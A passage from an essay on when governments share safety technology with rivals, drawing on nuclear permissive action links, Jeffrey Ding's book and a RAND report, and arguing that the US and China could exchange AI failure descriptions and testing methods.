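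The calculation doesn't apply to technology that the supplier wants even a rival to keep. During the Cold War, the United States developed permissive action links, coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Americans were safer if Soviet weapons had such locks too, because a rogue officer would find it harder to start a war.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding examined when the United States shared nuclear safety and security technology with its rivals in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024). It told the Soviet Union about its locks for nuclear weapons in the early 1960s, but was much more reluctant to help China in the 1990s. Ding argues that the complexity of the technology makes a large difference. A government can share a simple device by explaining the basic idea. More complex systems require experts from both sides to work together, which can reveal how the weapons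 are designed, and governments rarely allow this unless those experts already trust each other.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) applies the history of these locks to AI. It agrees that contact between experts now could make cooperation possible later, but warns that technical help with safety might also help China build more capable AI. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably, for instance, would also make it a better military assistant. RAND therefore considers it safer to discuss ways to manage risk and report accidents than to share technical methods.

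This caution is reasonable, though it rules out some of the help that might reduce accidents most. The two governments could still exchange descriptions of failures and ways of testing for them without handing over a model. Neither would need to threaten the other into using the information, since both want to avoid accidents with their own systems. Other countries would also benefit, because many of them run Chinese open-weight models that no American supplier controls, and better testing in China before release would make those models safer everywhere.
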